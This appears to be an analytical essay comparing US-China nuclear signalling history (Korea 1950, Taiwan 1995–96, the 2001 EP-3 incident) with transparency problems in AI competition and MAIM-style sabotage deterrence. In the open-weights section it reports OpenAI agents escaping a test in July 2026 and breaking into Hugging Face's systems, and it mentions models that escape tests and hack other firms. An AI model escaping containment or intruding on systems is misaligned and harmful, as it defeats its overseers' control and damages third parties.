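Mahnken and Evans distinguish three things a nuclear state can leave unclear. The first is the size and makeup of its arsenal. A rival that cannot judge these cannot tell whether the state could disarm it in a first strike, so it has reason to build more weapons and protect them better. The second is which of the state's missiles carry nuclear warheads and which carry conventional ones. An enemy that meant to hit only conventional missiles in a war might then hit nuclear ones, and the owner could conclude that its nuclear force was the target. The third is when the state would use nuclear weapons. A public promise about this does little to reduce the uncertainty if rivals doubt it.

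Outsiders did not even agree on how many warheads China already had. Mahnken and Evans gave an estimate of 280 in 2019. A year later the Pentagon put the figure at about 200 and expected it to at least double within a decade. Satellite images then showed around 300 new missile silos under construction. Radzinsky noted that each could hold a missile with several warheads. Filling all 300 silos would add 300 warheads at one per missile, or 900 at three per missile. Empty silos would add none, but they would still help China because an attacker could not be sure which ones were empty. An American planner who assumed the lowest figure would be taking a serious risk.

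Later estimates supported the pessimists. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s of nuclear warheads through 2024, well above the roughly 400 it had once expected by about 2030. It found that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That forecast is defensible, since the slowdown could be temporary. But it also shows how little credit a secretive country gets for apparent restraint, because outsiders cannot tell whether it chose to slow down or ran into difficulties.

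Radzinsky described two futures that fit the evidence available in 2021. In one, China kept its doctrine while acquiring better and more varied weapons. In the other, its hawks won the domestic debate and China built a force that rivaled or exceeded America's. He urged the Biden administration to think through both. Preparing for the worse one could mean more American weapons and missile defenses, which would strengthen the case in Beijing for more missiles and continued secrecy.

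A published total would reduce this guesswork but not end it. By 1969 American intelligence could count Soviet missile silos from satellites. Radzinsky recounts that the Soviet force had grown since 1962 from fewer than 50 vulnerable missiles to more than 1,000 in hardened silos. The United States could still retaliate against any attack, but even with the count, President Richard Nixon worried about Soviet intentions and wondered whether nuclear equality would make Moscow more aggressive. This partly supports the traditional Chinese view, although a Soviet promise of good behavior would hardly have satisfied Nixon.

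Beijing can see American requests for numbers as an attempt to find targets, because American planners could use a total to know when they had found everything. The fear has a historical basis, as officials in the Kennedy administration discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964.

Chinese experts have also objected that such requests are one-sided. Radzinsky reports that when the United States sought confidence-building measures, which can include exchanging data or giving notice of missile launches, Chinese experts replied that the United States already had too much confidence and security. The objection makes sense from the weaker side, which gains little reassurance from knowing exactly how far it is outnumbered.

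The two sides also read each other's research differently. According to Li, American experts look at the technologies a country has deployed or plans to deploy. Many Chinese believe that falling behind invites attack even if the missing technology is not yet in service, a lesson they draw from the Western invasion of China in the First Opium War. China has therefore run some weapons projects only to master the technology. It worked on a neutron bomb, for example, but decided not to deploy it. An American analyst who discovered such a project would probably expect China to deploy the weapon. Chinese experts worry that American missile defense research will give the United States a scientific lead, a concern that Li says the two countries' nuclear dialogues have ignored. He warns that both countries' worries can lead to overreaction.

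### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

In AI, the roles partly reverse. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run, test and modify the model. Leading American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret.

Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defense, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said it used a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI to analyze a July 2026 break-in to its systems by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. It said it did so after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. But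 experts warn that others can modify and redistribute open models with little oversight.

Beijing now worries about systems it cannot inspect. On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure.

Later that month Liu Chong called on American companies to lead in disclosing the risks of AI. Liu heads a research center on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to Chen's ministry. The South Korean correspondent 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu attributed growing outside concern to the fact that so many of the most advanced American models are closed. Liu also wanted closer supervision of leading AI companies, to keep a few of them from in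 effect deciding how the world governs the technology. He did not ask either country to share core technologies or model parameters, and he preferred a common vocabulary for risks to an abstract "red line".

China expects the stronger side to accept more openness than the weaker one in both nuclear weapons and AI, although Liu's request looks like a reversal of its nuclear position. Liu is a researcher with links to an intelligence ministry, and he is asking American companies about their most advanced systems, so his request invites the same kind of suspicion that Beijing feels when Americans ask for warhead numbers.

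Leaving out model parameters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because information about a model's risks is often information about its abilities. A company that reports its model escaped from a test and broke into another firm's servers also reveals how good the model is at hacking. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, also excludes trade secrets and sensitive training data from cooperation, but would have the two countries exchange warnings and work together on testing models. Detailed test results would also reveal the models' abilities.

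American companies already disclose some risks. Anthropic warned investors about "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as Mint's *AI race* notes. But when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for moderating the pace of advanced AI development in September 2026, the state-run China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The commentator 郑 was more balanced, arguing that the companies had kept racing while they warned and so might be using safety to gain an advantage, but that real incidents also lay behind their concern. An accurate disclosure can therefore fail to persuade a rival that distrusts the motive for making it.

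Open weights also reveal less about China than they might seem to. They show a finished model that a company chose to release, but not a model still in training, a stronger one that the company keeps for itself, or a military project. The Chinese government may know more. It can require AI providers to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, while Washington relies more on voluntary commitments, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. But what companies tell Chinese regulators does not necessarily reach anyone abroad.

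### Why outsiders struggle to observe AI progress

The MAIM proposal for deterrence by sabotage assumes that each government can tell in time how close its rival is to AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither government can do so reliably.

Computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed at considerably lower cost and with much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The case shows that chip counts can mislead, but outsiders learned of this advance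 because DeepSeek published the model, which a secret government program would not do.

Even good intelligence may arrive too late. AI Frontiers suggests that a laboratory could make a breakthrough before its rivals understood what had happened, and cites a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable within minutes, hours or days. This scenario is the most speculative part of the argument. If progress takes months, intelligence services will have more time to notice it, though they will still have to recognize what they are seeing.

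There are also many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. According to AI Frontiers, China has the easier task of gathering intelligence, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's authoritarian system makes foreign spying harder. Chinese companies also have close ties to a state that can demand their help, but their open models partly offset the American disadvantage.

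Spying on a rival's AI projects can raise tensions. A spy who enters a laboratory's network to learn how far a project has advanced can also steal the results, and the laboratory cannot easily tell which the spy intended. A state that fears sabotage also has an incentive to seem less advanced than it is.

That incentive makes even frank statements hard to interpret. Mint reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies are debating. He may be right about China's position, but an American analyst looking for deception could take the remark as an attempt to hide progress.

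A government can overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In one example from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American sabotage could then start a conflict over a threat that did not exist. In the opposite case, American intelligence misses a powerful new model design and China gains a decisive lead. A government that considers such a lead intolerable will be tempted to act on weak evidence, much as a nuclear planner assumes that a rival's missile silos are full. Its rival can foresee this and has a reason to hide more or to strike first.

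Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, recognize part of the problem. They want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services. They expect cyber espionage to be relatively easy and think AI-assisted verification could help later, when developers may need less computing power. But according to AI Frontiers, these verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

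However, MAIM may work without perfect observation. A state secretly pursuing dominance cannot be sure that its rival has failed to notice, and that uncertainty might be enough to restrain it. But this does not help a state whose innocent project has been misread, because it has no dangerous work to give up and may be unable to prove that convincingly.

Sabotage also raises a harder version of the first-strike problem. A missile takes time to build and move, but a model's weights are a file that its developers can copy to another data center. To destroy a finished model, an attacker would have to find every copy, and its rival could make more during the search.

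## China's warning before it entered the Korean War

In October 1950 China warned the United States that it would act if American troops entered North Korea. The troops went in anyway, and China sent an army that drove them back. Many American documents and some Chinese and Soviet ones are now open, so historians can trace the warning from what China intended to what the United States inferred.

The war had begun in June, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided them. An American-led United Nations (UN) force under General Douglas MacArthur came to the South's defense. In September he landed troops at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army collapsed. On 27 September President Harry Truman authorized him to pursue it across the parallel unless Soviet or Chinese forces had intervened or seemed about to. The American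 aim had grown from rescuing South Korea to uniting Korea under one government.

### What Zhou Enlai said

Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, first warned the United States in public. In a speech for the first anniversary of Communist rule, he said China would not "stand idle" if imperialism invaded a neighbor's territory, according to China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950). In the early hours of 3 October, he summoned the Indian ambassador, K.M. Panikkar, and specified a threshold.

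*Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), the Chinese record of their talk, appeared in 1990 in a collection of Zhou's diplomatic papers and is available from the Wilson Center. Zhou said American troops were trying to cross the 38th parallel and widen the war. If they really did, China could not sit by and ignore it: *women yao guan* (我们要管). He asked Panikkar to report this to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru.

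*Women* means "we", and *yao* expresses an intention or a need. *Guan* (管) can mean to manage or be in charge of something, as parents do with their children, or to concern oneself with it, as a busybody does with other people's affairs. The Wilson Center's English summary uses the phrase "take charge of the issue", which sounds as if Beijing meant to run Korea. In *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), the historian Chen Jian translates the Chinese as "We will be forced to intervene", which adds a reluctance that the original does not clearly express. "We will intervene" is probably closest, but it is still more military than *guan*, which could also cover sending weapons or taking diplomatic action.

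Panikkar pressed for details. Zhou said the fighting should stop at once, foreign troops should leave Korea, and the countries concerned should negotiate a settlement at the UN. He only repeated that China would *guan* if the Americans crossed the parallel. He did not explicitly say that China would stay out if they stopped there, although his condition implied it. Panikkar then warned that American troops might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

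### How the message changed on its way to Washington

The United States did not recognize China's Communist government and had no embassy in Beijing, so the warning traveled through Indian and British diplomats. The American embassy in London cabled it to Washington on 3 October. Two days later James Webb, the acting secretary of state, passed it to twelve American missions and asked what they knew of Chinese and Soviet plans. In Webb's version, given in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), China would send troops into North Korea to help defend it if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

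This is clearer than the Chinese record, which mentions neither sending troops nor an exemption for South Koreans. Zhou may have said more than the Chinese editors printed, or one of the diplomats may have made explicit what he thought Zhou meant. In either case, American officials did not have to interpret the verb *guan*, so its ambiguity cannot explain why they went ahead.

Zhou cared whether the troops crossing the 38th parallel were South Korean or American. When he and Panikkar discussed the latest news from Korea, he remarked that one report of a crossing did not specify which they were. South Korean units, which served under MacArthur, the UN commander, had already crossed by then. If Zhou's warning had applied to all "UN forces", those units would have violated its condition before it arrived.

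Diplomats had already blurred this distinction in September. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950) relayed one report that China favored intervening if "UN forces" crossed and another that it was considering intervening if "US forces" did, without remarking on the difference. Some later accounts also omit the distinction. In *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*, the US Army historian Thompson writes that Zhou threatened to act if UN forces crossed.

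In early October, however, the distinction reached the officials who needed it. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia at the State Department, thought Zhou was probably bluffing but advised sending only South Koreans north of the parallel in case he was not. Chen reports that the National Security Council had already suggested that using only South Koreans in the North would make Soviet or Chinese intervention less likely. MacArthur's orders of 27 September let only South Koreans operate in the northeastern provinces. Zhou's condition therefore left the United States an option that its own planners had considered, but Truman's government did not take it.

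### Why American officials doubted the warning

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) is the fullest study of what these officials wrote at the time. Many State Department officials distrusted Panikkar. On 2 October, just before Zhou's message arrived, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) dismissed earlier warnings that India had relayed, partly because it considered India biased against American policy in Korea. Panikkar's reports had also been mixed. On 20 September he had seemed to support the CIA's view that China was not fighting in Korea, while warning that a crossing might bring China or the Soviet Union into the war.

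Distrust of the messenger explains only part of the disbelief. Kirk had also heard from a Dutch diplomat that the Netherlands' representative in Beijing thought the Chinese were seriously considering intervention. He doubted that report too, arguing that the logical time for China to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces were barely holding a small area around the port of Pusan and a mass of Chinese troops could have defeated them. He suspected that Beijing was trying to bluff the UN into stopping at the 38th parallel, though he added that "prudence is indicated".

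The CIA and MacArthur also thought the best moment for China to intervene had passed, and Chinese leaders had made a similar calculation. The historian Donggil Kim shows in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* that Mao Zedong wanted to send troops in July and August, while North Korea was winning. In late August Zhou regretted that China had not used its border army to help push South Korea's leader into the sea. American officials were wrong to assume that China would accept a North Korean defeat because the easiest time to prevent it had passed.

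Many officials also believed that Moscow controlled Chinese policy. The Soviet Union was keeping its distance from the war, so they expected China to do the same. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to fight the United States. China had barely emerged from civil war, had little air power and could expect American bombing.

Chen attributes much of this confidence to American contempt for the Chinese. But Ovodenko notes that in September the CIA had predicted that a Chinese invasion of French Indochina would win an almost complete victory, even if the French had American supplies. The agency evidently thought a Chinese army could beat a Western one, so it may have overrated American troops more than it underrated Chinese ones.

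American officials also misjudged how China would interpret their assurances. Acheson and his colleagues said repeatedly that the United States had no designs on China, and they proposed a UN investigation after American planes hit targets in Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea. They assumed Beijing would recognize these statements as sincere. Yet in June Truman had sent the US Navy's Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which protected the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, who had lost the civil war. According to the Indian reports that Kirk relayed, Chinese leaders believed the Americans meant to carry the war into China and return the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to power.

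### Growing worry and an unchanged advance

In the traditional account, which Allen Whiting established in 1960, Washington ignored China's warnings. Chen rejects much of Whiting's explanation of China's motives but agrees that the Americans totally ignored Zhou's message. But Ovodenko finds that American officials, including many who still thought Chinese intervention unlikely, noticed the warnings and grew more worried as they accumulated.

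National Security Council reports hardly discussed Chinese intervention in early July but called it a "strong" possibility by late August, before the September warnings. After Zhou's message, the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Its director, Edmund Clubb, recommended considering an Indian proposal for a settlement at the UN. On 9 October Ambassador-at-Large Philip Jessup told Acheson it was reasonable to assume that China feared an invasion of Manchuria.

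That same day the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent MacArthur new instructions that dealt only with China. If Chinese forces intervened, he should keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. The order suggests that officials had not ignored the warning, but it prepared MacArthur to fight the Chinese rather than avoid them.

There is less evidence that Truman himself was worried. He read the CIA's reports, and Ovodenko says Truman called a meeting with MacArthur on Wake Island partly to hear the general's view of the danger. When they met on 15 October, Truman asked about the chances of Soviet or Chinese intervention. MacArthur answered that the best time for it had passed. He said China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu River, which separates it from Korea, and that UN forces would slaughter them. Chinese divisions began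 crossing within four days, and in late November they launched an offensive that forced MacArthur's troops into a long retreat.

Ovodenko's findings change the explanation of why China's warning failed. American officials' letters and memos show that they repeated the threat and its condition correctly, argued about it and mostly disbelieved it. They went wrong at the last step, when they drew conclusions from the warning, though a few came close to getting it right. Ovodenko cannot say why Clubb, Johnson and Jessup read the same reports differently from their colleagues. He suggests that knowledge of China might explain some of the difference, but leaves this for others to test.

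Although China's earlier warning had come true, British officials did not fully believe the next one. In February 1951, with the two armies at war, Zhou summoned Panikkar again and told him the conflict was likely to spread. The American diplomat Penfield (1951) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Penfield) to the Secretary of State* that the British Foreign Office generally saw this as merely more propaganda.

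### Beijing's own hesitation

American officials were trying to read China's intentions before its government had settled them. On 2 July Zhou had told the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, that Chinese troops disguised as Koreans would fight if the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. He asked for Soviet air cover, and Stalin promised it three days later. Kim concludes that China's entry depended on Soviet air cover as well as on whether the Americans crossed the parallel. The published record does not show Zhou mentioning the air cover to Panikkar.

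The table combines the accounts of Chen, Kim and Ovodenko.

| Date in October 1950 | In Beijing and Moscow | In Washington and Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | North Korea asks for Chinese troops; Mao and a few senior colleagues favor sending them | South Korean troops advance north of the parallel |
| 3 | Zhou warns Panikkar; Mao tells the Soviet Union and North Korea that China will not send troops | The State Department receives Zhou's warning |
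| 4–5 | Most speakers in the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, have doubts, but it then backs intervention | Officials debate whether Zhou is bluffing |
| 7–8 | Mao orders troops to prepare to enter Korea | American troops cross the parallel |
| 11–12 | Without prompt Soviet air cover, Zhou and Stalin agree that China will stay out; Mao confirms this | The CIA finds no convincing sign that China intends full-scale intervention |
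| 13 | The Politburo decides to send troops without Soviet air cover | The advance continues |

Two messages from Mao to Stalin at the start of October contradict each other. Chen quotes one from Chinese sources, in which Mao says China will send troops and asks for Soviet weapons. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* reports another from Russian archives, in which Mao says China had planned to send several divisions but had reconsidered because this could bring open war with the United States and drag in the Soviet Union. The most likely explanation is that Mao drafted the first message but did not send it. Chen, who wrote before historians had the Russian version, treated it as sent.

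Other evidence suggests that Beijing had not fully committed itself. *Zhou Enlai and China's Response to the Korean War* (Kraus, 2012) notes that in September and October Zhou was still sending the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, advice on how to win a "protracted war". Lin Biao, one of China's most successful generals, had refused to command the intervention. He cited his health, but he also argued against fighting a technologically superior enemy.

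Zhou may have chosen *guan* because it would fit whether China sent an army, sent supplies or did neither, but no available document shows why he used it. Beijing was still undecided, but the version of his message that reached Washington made China sound more committed than it was.

This also makes the charge that Zhou was bluffing look less foolish, because China might well have stayed out at the time he spoke. On 12 October the CIA's finding that China showed no clear intention to intervene on a large scale matched what Mao was telling Stalin. The finding was correct for only a day, and the CIA's reason for it was wrong. The agency thought Soviet caution would restrain China, but Stalin had been urging Mao to fight while keeping Soviet forces out.

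### Whether a fully understood warning would have stopped the war

Chen believes there was little chance of keeping China out, because Mao wanted more than a safe border. Mao felt responsible for revolution across Asia, and hoped that a victory over the United States would raise China's standing and keep up revolutionary energy at home. He already leaned toward sending troops in early August, long before American troops approached the 38th parallel. In the message that he probably did not send, he planned to begin defensively and then use Soviet weapons to drive the Americans out of Korea, which a halt at the parallel would not have achieved.

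Chen suggests that even if Mao was determined to fight, Zhou may have warned the Americans to delay the UN advance while Chinese troops got ready, or to show people in China and abroad that Beijing had tried everything before using force. Chen does not rule out that the warning was a sincere attempt to avoid war. Kim's chronology makes this more plausible, because a government that was telling its allies it would not fight had good reason to hope a threat would work.

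Kim also finds a more limited military aim. In his account, Chinese leaders expected the enemy to stop at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, well north of the parallel, once Chinese troops arrived. China could then hold the territory north of that line without a battle. If that was their main goal, an American halt at the parallel would have given them more than they expected to gain by sending troops. The two refusals in October also show that Mao's wider ambitions did not make intervention inevitable. Chen's evidence about those ambitions is still valuable, but he probably overstates how fixed the decision was.

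Washington might not have halted even if it had believed Zhou. The Joint Chiefs and Acheson thought stopping at the parallel would leave South Korea open to another invasion. Loy Henderson, the American ambassador to India, said a halt would make no strategic sense even if China might intervene. MacArthur's orders already allowed for fighting Chinese troops, and his superiors expected him to win. To change course, they would have had to believe that China would fight and that it could inflict a serious defeat, but Zhou's message did not address China's ability to do so.

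If Washington had believed the warning, it might still have strengthened Johnson's case for sending only South Korean troops. That would have met Zhou's condition as Washington understood it, although nobody knows whether China would have let South Korean troops destroy North Korea. Zhou could also have given the warning earlier. Truman had already approved the advance by 3 October, so heeding the warning meant reversing a decision in front of allies and voters. He still had a few days to do so, because American troops did not cross the 38th parallel in strength until 7 October, but Acheson thought looking timid was riskier than continuing.

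On 10 October, after the Americans had crossed the 38th parallel, China's foreign ministry again declared that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". James Wilkinson, the American consul general in Hong Kong, reported that the news unsettled the city's gold market (*The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, 1950). Most people there still thought China unlikely to join the war.

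The wording of Zhou's warning did little harm, because Washington received a clearer version than the one in the Chinese record. The indirect channel gave officials a reason to discount it, but they had also discounted a report from a Dutch diplomat they had no particular reason to distrust. The larger problem was that most of them did not find the threat credible. They thought China would lose too much by fighting, and that if it did fight, the United States would lose too little to justify stopping the advance. The warning came six days after Truman had authorized that advance and ten days before China finally decided to carry out its threat.

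## Signals misread in crises since 1995

American officials understood China's 1950 warning over Korea but mostly did not believe it. Analysts have since looked for ways to tell in advance which Chinese warnings are serious.

### Judging a warning by its speaker and phrasing

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, two American specialists on China, study official warnings in crises from 1961 to 2004. They argue that the issuer's rank and choice of phrase show how serious a warning is.

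One ranking of Chinese signals covers leaders, government bodies and articles in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The lowest levels are provincial officials, remarks at foreign ministry briefings and minor commentaries. The highest are the party's general secretary, formal government statements and *People's Daily* editorials.

The phrases also form a scale. At the mild end, Chinese officials say that a rival is "playing with fire". Next, they say that nobody should mistake China's restraint for weakness, and then that China "cannot stand idly by", a phrase they also used over Korea. Higher up, they say that China's forbearance "has limits" and that the rival will get the punishment it deserves. Near the top, they tell the rival not to complain later that it was not clearly warned.

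China's border conflict with Vietnam in 1978–79 is the clearest example, because Chinese statements became more forceful and came from higher-ranking speakers before China attacked.

| Date | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| July 1978 | Officials in two border provinces | Protests that Vietnam is driving ethnic Chinese across the border |
| 7 November | Foreign ministry | China has shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance" |
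| 10 November | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear"; "How far will you go?" |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry | China's forbearance and restraint have a limit |
| 25 December | *People's Daily* editorial | "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance" |
| 17 February 1979 | Chinese government | China is "forced to counterattack" |

The November editorial appeared a week after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union. The 25 December editorial coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Chinese-backed Cambodia. Godwin and Miller interpret the first editorial as an implicit threat of force and the second as a sign that Beijing had decided to attack Vietnam.

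They predict that China will keep warning before it uses force over a major interest, both to avoid fighting and to justify fighting if it does. They expect a surprise attack without such warnings only where China could win quickly and leave the enemy unable to respond. The nearest example is its seizure of some of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, and even then China had threatened force earlier that month. But warnings do not reveal when or where an attack will come. In 1979 the PLA surprised Vietnam even though Vietnam could tell that China was about to attack.

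China's warnings are less useful for predicting whether it will attack at all. In the crises that Godwin and Miller discuss, they preceded fighting four times, in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. No war followed in five other crises, one over American intervention in Vietnam in the 1960s and four over Taiwan (1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04).

China's warnings were strongest in 1999, after Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. *People's Daily* revived a type of authoritative article it had not used since the 1960s. A foreign ministry spokesman said Lee was pushing Taiwan's people "nearer to the abyss of war", and a communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported orders to prepare for mobilization. The warnings faded in mid-September, after President Bill Clinton reassured China's leader, Jiang Zemin,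 about American policy and Taiwan's bid for a United Nations seat failed. China had fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995–96 after less intense warnings, but it fired none in 1999.

An analyst who had learned the scale from the Vietnam case would probably have expected war in 1999. The scale seems to be a better measure of how strongly Beijing objects than of what it will do. The warnings may have prevented war by frightening Taiwan or prompting American reassurances, but Beijing might have used the same words even if it had never intended to attack.

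The method also requires care with sources. Minor commentators use many of the same phrases, so "playing with fire" means little unless a senior figure says it. Newspapers also introduce and drop formats over time. Washington has its own version of the scale, in which officials move from saying "no option has been taken off the table" to "all options are on the table".

Governments can also read silence as a signal. Godwin and Miller describe a hypothetical crisis in the South China Sea in which American officials can't agree whether canceling military exercises would look weak, so they give no clear answer. Beijing issues a harsher warning after each silence, and its foreign minister threatens to send more forces just as Washington is about to propose a meeting. The scenario shows how a slow reply could turn a request for talks into a military confrontation.

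### RAND's test for serious threats

*Deciphering Chinese Deterrence Signalling in the New Era* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Grossman and colleagues, 2021), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, develops a broader test with seven case studies. The test is meant to account for China's stronger military and its use of social media. In July 2016, for example, Chinese bombers flew over Scarborough Shoal after China lost an international arbitration case over its claims in the South China Sea. The air force first announced the flight on Weibo, a Chinese social network, according to ThePrint's *No traditional deterrence*.

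RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) summarizes the test. An analyst considers the strategic background, what China said or did, the intended audience, the speaker's authority and how widely other official sources repeated the message. For policymakers in a hurry, there are six questions:

- Has the foreign or defense ministry, or a higher authority, issued a warning?
- Have trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, passed on the same message?
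- Has China applied several rounds of nonmilitary pressure?
- Has it moved forces closer?
- Has it held exercises nearby?
- Has it tested weapons it would use in such a conflict?

RAND applied the test to a threat made against Australia in May 2021, when Hu Xijin, editor of the state-run Global Times, wrote that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian bases if Australian troops fought China in the Taiwan Strait. No Chinese ministry had repeated the threat. The only question to which RAND gave even a partial "yes" was whether China was applying nonmilitary pressure, and that pressure concerned other disputes, such as Australia's support for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. RAND concluded that Beijing was not seriously threatening an attack.

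RAND's conclusion was sensible but easy to reach. Hu's threat applied only if Australia joined a war that has not happened, so the absence of Chinese missile strikes since then does not prove RAND right.

The Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 is a harder test of the six questions. By March 1996 China had issued high-level warnings, applied political pressure, held exercises and fired missiles, so at least four of the answers were "yes". The questions would have correctly indicated a serious threat, but anyone who used them to predict an invasion would have been wrong.

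ThePrint notes that routine Chinese exercises and weapons tests are becoming harder to distinguish from signals sent during a crisis. Analysts will raise many false alarms if they treat all such activity as a warning, but they may miss a real threat if they dismiss it as routine.

Both methods are designed for deliberate Chinese warnings, so they are little help when a crisis begins with an accident or when China is trying to interpret American behavior.

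### The Taiwan Strait missile tests of 1995–96

For months in 1995, the Clinton administration told Beijing that it would not let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States. Lee wanted to attend an event at Cornell University, where he had earned his doctorate. The House of Representatives voted 396–0, and the Senate 97–1, for nonbinding resolutions asking the administration to give him a visa. On 22 May the administration reversed its position and agreed to let him visit.

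Washington regarded Taiwanese President Lee Teng-hui's 1995 visit to the United States as a private trip that President Clinton had allowed under pressure from Congress. According to Godwin and Miller, Beijing appears to have seen it as the last straw in a gradual U.S. effort to improve official relations with Taiwan. President George H.W. Bush had decided to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft in 1992, and Clinton had approved higher-level contacts in 1994.

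The next day China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, warned the American ambassador of "grave consequences" unless Washington reversed the decision. The visit went ahead, and that summer China recalled its ambassador, postponed talks with Taiwan and fired missiles into the East China Sea. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired more missiles into waters near the island's two largest ports.

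China also conducted an underground nuclear test during the crisis, as Carter notes. Its defense minister said China would "not sit idle if foreign forces interfere" in reunification. That phrase ranks fairly low on Godwin and Miller's scale. An analyst who looked only at the words could have underestimated the threat, though the missiles made it hard to miss.

American leaders took the tests as intimidation rather than the start of an invasion. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later recalled telling a visiting Chinese official that there would be "grave consequences" if Chinese weapons hit Taiwan, a phrase Qian had also used and both sides understood. The United States then sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Lee told voters that the missiles carried dummy warheads, and he won the election with 54 percent of the vote.

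No evidence has emerged that China was about to invade, so Washington seems to have interpreted the missile tests correctly. The more serious misreading had come earlier, on both sides. Beijing relied on an assurance that the administration was not strong enough to keep, then took the reversal as a deliberate change of policy. Washington considered the visit private and underestimated how strongly China would respond to it.

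The missiles and carriers were easy to see, and wording caused neither mistake. The two governments did disagree about the visit's political significance. But even if Beijing had understood that Congress forced the decision, it could still have objected to the visit, and it would have learned that the president's word on Taiwan was not final.

The Chinese response fits the concept of weishe well. Beijing first tried to compel Washington to withdraw the visa. When that failed, it used missile tests to discourage further visits and any move toward independence. American officials could recognize both demands without knowing the concept.

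The threats failed to stop Lee's visit or his election, but they may have had some effect on Washington. In Shanghai in 1998, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Beijing could conclude that pressure had worked, and Americans could credit the carriers with restraining China, so each government had grounds to repeat what it had done.

### Two meanings of "very sorry" in 2001

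On 1 April 2001 a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

After an American EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials said the EP-3 had turned into the fighter, while American officials said the fighter had flown dangerously close. Godwin and Miller blame an aggressive Chinese pilot but do not think he meant to hit the EP-3. The two presidents had a hotline, but neither side used it.

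Jiang demanded an apology. Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed regret, but the United States refused to apologize because it did not accept that its crew had done anything wrong. American and Chinese diplomats then negotiated a letter, which Ambassador Joseph Prueher delivered to Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan on 11 April.

The letter used the phrase "very sorry" twice but did not accept blame for the collision either time. It asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that the Americans were "very sorry for their loss". It also said they were very sorry that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance.

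In English, people say they are sorry both when they sympathize and when they admit a fault. Chinese has separate expressions for the two. *Yihan* (遗憾) conveys regret without guilt, while *daoqian* (道歉), the word Beijing used in its demand, means to apologize. Chinese state media translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi* (深表歉意), which suggests that the speaker regrets having wronged someone. That is closer to an apology than the English, though it is still not *daoqian*.

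China presented the letter as an apology and let the crew leave the next day. Washington said it had expressed sorrow but had not apologized. American officials had expected Beijing to describe the letter in its own way, and they accepted this because they wanted the crew back.

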